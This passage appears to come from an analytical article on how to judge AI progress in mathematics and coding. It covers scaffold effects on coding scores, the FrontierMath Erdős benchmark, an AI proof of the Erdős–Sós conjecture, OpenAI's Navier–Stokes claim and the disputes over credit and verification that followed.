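The one exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, which scored 10 points below its starting model. SWE-Lego wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so in most sessions the scaffold carried out no actions. The low score reflects this mismatch, not a loss of programming ability.

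Thangarajah et al. then tried to teach a model planning habits that would work in any scaffold. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful sessions that another model, GLM-4.7, had recorded in Claude Code. Without a separate planning step, the fine-tuned model's success rate rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, but only from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode (eight more issues out of 500) and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah et al. call what the model learned a structural skill that transfers, but most of the improvement did not carry over to the other two scaffolds.

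They also gave the original Qwen3-Coder a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised its success rate in Claude Code from 42.8% to 57.8% without further training. A plan that Qwen3-Coder wrote for itself raised it to 48.2%. In the first case, the scaffold did add reasoning that Qwen3-Coder hadn't produced, because Claude supplied it. The planning step also allowed extra time to explore the code, which may explain part of both gains.

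Thangarajah's training imitated another model's sessions, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning would transfer. But reinforcement learning also rewards whatever works in the training scaffold, including its file formats and required order of steps. A model trained that way could solve more problems in that scaffold only because it had learned to operate the scaffold. To find out whether the model has become a better programmer, researchers would need to repeat the many-attempt comparison in scaffolds it has never used.

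## Results on problems with no known solution

An open problem has no known solution, so solving one is strong evidence that a model isn't just recalling a published answer, as it may be on an ordinary benchmark. But the answer may be in a paper that specialists have overlooked, and a new proof may only combine known methods.

### Solutions that already existed

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

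Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the episode as a bad sign for OpenAI's pursuit of superintelligence. Finding those papers was still useful, because mathematicians in different fields often use different terms for the same thing, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new.

### Solutions that combine known ideas

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. These were new theorems, but Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting relied on recent ideas without properly citing them. One of the two improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in very high-dimensional spaces. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at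 Yeshiva University, said its central argument came from a 2016 paper of his.

The other result settled a question about groups, a kind of algebraic structure. Astra showed that some groups can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way, and its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned by the result until he traced where the ideas came from. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

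Both reactions are reasonable, because mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known parts. Researchers chose the parts in advance in the composition experiments, but someone has to trace the parts of a research proof in the literature afterwards, and experts may disagree about how hard the missing step was.

### A fixed list of 68 problems

Companies tend to announce their successes and say little about failed attempts, costs or human help. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to correct this with a benchmark for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose the 68 problems he thought most interesting and difficult from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

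The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. The scaffold gives it a command line, mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier, but no internet access or human guidance.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but at a cost of $405, so it didn't count. The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and a different agent set-up. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

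| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
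| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 of the remaining problems, produced nothing.

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed at both. A score of two to zero could easily be luck, but the repeated successes make Astra's lead more convincing. Adamczewski and Bloom call the ability new, but the other models tried each problem only once, which is weak evidence about whether they could solve it with more attempts.

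The other models may also have found correct arguments that they couldn't write in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much longer a proof can be in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof for an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library.

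Problem 126 provides some evidence that Astra did not take its answer from an obscure paper. The problem concerns how many primes divide the sum of at least one pair of numbers in a set of n whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the count grows at least as fast as log n. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the lower bound from about 14 to 1,000. Astra's four successful attempts contained three apparently different proofs, two of which gave weaker bounds. A model drawing on a published proof would be more likely to give the same one each time.

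By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the new solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. OpenAI didn't produce them under the benchmark's limits, so the 17 can't be compared directly with the two Astra solved.

### One proof in detail

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than n(k − 2)/2 lines contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. For example, a graph with 12 points and 13 lines must contain every tree with four points. Twelve lines aren't enough, because they could form four separate triangles, each with only three points.

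Mathematicians already had an easy proof that about twice as many lines would be enough, and they had proved the full conjecture in many special cases. Astra proved the conjecture in general by counting one collection of objects in two ways.

For a graph with n points and m lines, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to list the points in order, v₁ to vₙ, and mark one later point, vⱼ, that a line joins to v₁. Any of the m lines can join v₁ and vⱼ, and either of its ends can be v₁. The point vⱼ can then go in any of the n − 1 places after v₁, and the other points can go in any order.

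Now choose a tree with k points and call one of them its root. Let C be the number of marked orders in which the points from v₁ to vⱼ already contain the tree, with its root at v₁. Astra proved that

2m(n − 1)! ≤ C + (k − 2) · n!

The reason is easiest to see when the tree is a star, with a central root joined to k − 1 other points. Suppose we go through one order from left to right and mark each neighbour of v₁. The star is complete once we have marked k − 1 neighbours, so at most k − 2 marks come too early to count towards C. Summing over all n! orders gives the last term. For other trees, Astra used induction, which builds up from smaller cases.

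If the graph doesn't contain the tree, C is zero. Dividing both sides by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so the graph has at most n(k − 2)/2 lines. Any graph with more lines therefore contains the tree.

Counting something in two ways is a standard technique, but Astra found the right thing to count and an induction that works for every tree. People supplied the question, the software and Lean's library of existing mathematics. Bloom, who describes the proof as "surprisingly short and elegant", later wrote an informal explanation of it. Lean verified that the proof is correct, but it cannot check whether the proof is original, and experts will need time to compare it with earlier work. On the evidence so far, though, this hardly counts as retrieval.

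### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force pushes it. This setup meets the problem's official terms, but the proof leaves open whether a singularity can form without an external force.

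Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces much of the strategy to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved flows, or "layers", into one that breaks down. Their method could produce singularities, but the force it needed wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem. OpenAI's system found a way to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled to see it solved but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

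OpenAI used an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, in a scaffold that ran about 10,000 agents at once. The agents could run code, read stored web pages and send messages within their groups. They found a proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens, and Astra then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars.

OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a singularity. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes from the other prize problems and gave them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas each group of agents had produced and pass them to the others.

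Lean has checked the argument, but mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours* reports that the Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been published for two years and generally accepted. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### Who deserves the credit

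Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same approach with language models for about a year. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems.

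Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had used OpenAI's models among others, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. It acknowledges their priority on the version of the Euler problem with an external force. It also says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

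This matters for more than credit, because researchers test models on open problems assuming that no solution was available to learn from. A company's models, however, may learn from unpublished work that no literature search would find. Nothing in the public record shows that this happened here, but outsiders can't examine the training data to check. Even a rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful, since it suggests where a large effort is likely to succeed.

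### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by a fixed procedure that used an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Two of the best-known results did not come from this procedure. One concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and the other is a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

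The number of problems attempted is useful because earlier announcements usually left it out. But 372 out of 4,000 isn't a success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, and some of those may be wrong.

Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but many do not. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, that the company had published about half of the results without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. OpenAI said it had found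 the errors itself.

Independent mathematicians have confirmed little of the collection so far. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings, and early press reports describe no outside confirmation of the most famous claims. These include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important conjecture about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Some of the papers are also very hard to read. One journal editor told Information Age that he would have thrown a paper on one of his favourite problems "straight into the bin". Such writing makes it slower to check whether a proof is correct or new, though it doesn't make the proof wrong.

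### Separating training from the scaffold

Astra's results show that a complete system can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but not which part of the system made this possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to separate their effects.

All five models in Epoch AI's benchmark ran in the same scaffold, so a better scaffold can't be why Astra did best. Elaborate scaffolds also may not matter much for this kind of work. On another set of open conjectures, Adamczewski found that memory, helper agents and a library of papers brought no improvement over a basic ReAct agent. But even the basic agent could run code and try again after an error. Nobody has reported how Astra would do on these problems without such tools, or whether 10,000 agents working separately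 could have found the Navier–Stokes proof.

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to save a copy of the model from just before that training and run it on the same problems with the same scaffold and budget. The developer should also run the base model, giving it some worked examples of how to use the tools.

Each version would then need many attempts. If the version from before reinforcement learning proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture even twice in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning would only have made the model more likely to solve a problem it could already solve. If that version failed all 1,000 times, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had widened the range of problems the model can solve.

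A similar comparison would measure the effect of the scaffold. The developer could give the finished model the same budget as the full scaffold for separate attempts, with Lean checking each answer and no messages or notes shared between attempts. If this solved as many problems as the full scaffold, the scaffold's main contribution would be extra attempts and a reliable verifier. The developer would also have to publish its prompts, its failures and any human decisions made during the search.

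At $300 per attempt, 256 attempts at each of the 68 problems would cost about $5.2 million for each version of the model. That may be about as much as OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes alone. Testing only the five problems that Astra solved would cost $384,000 per version, but it would favour Astra by leaving out any problem that an earlier version could solve and Astra could not.
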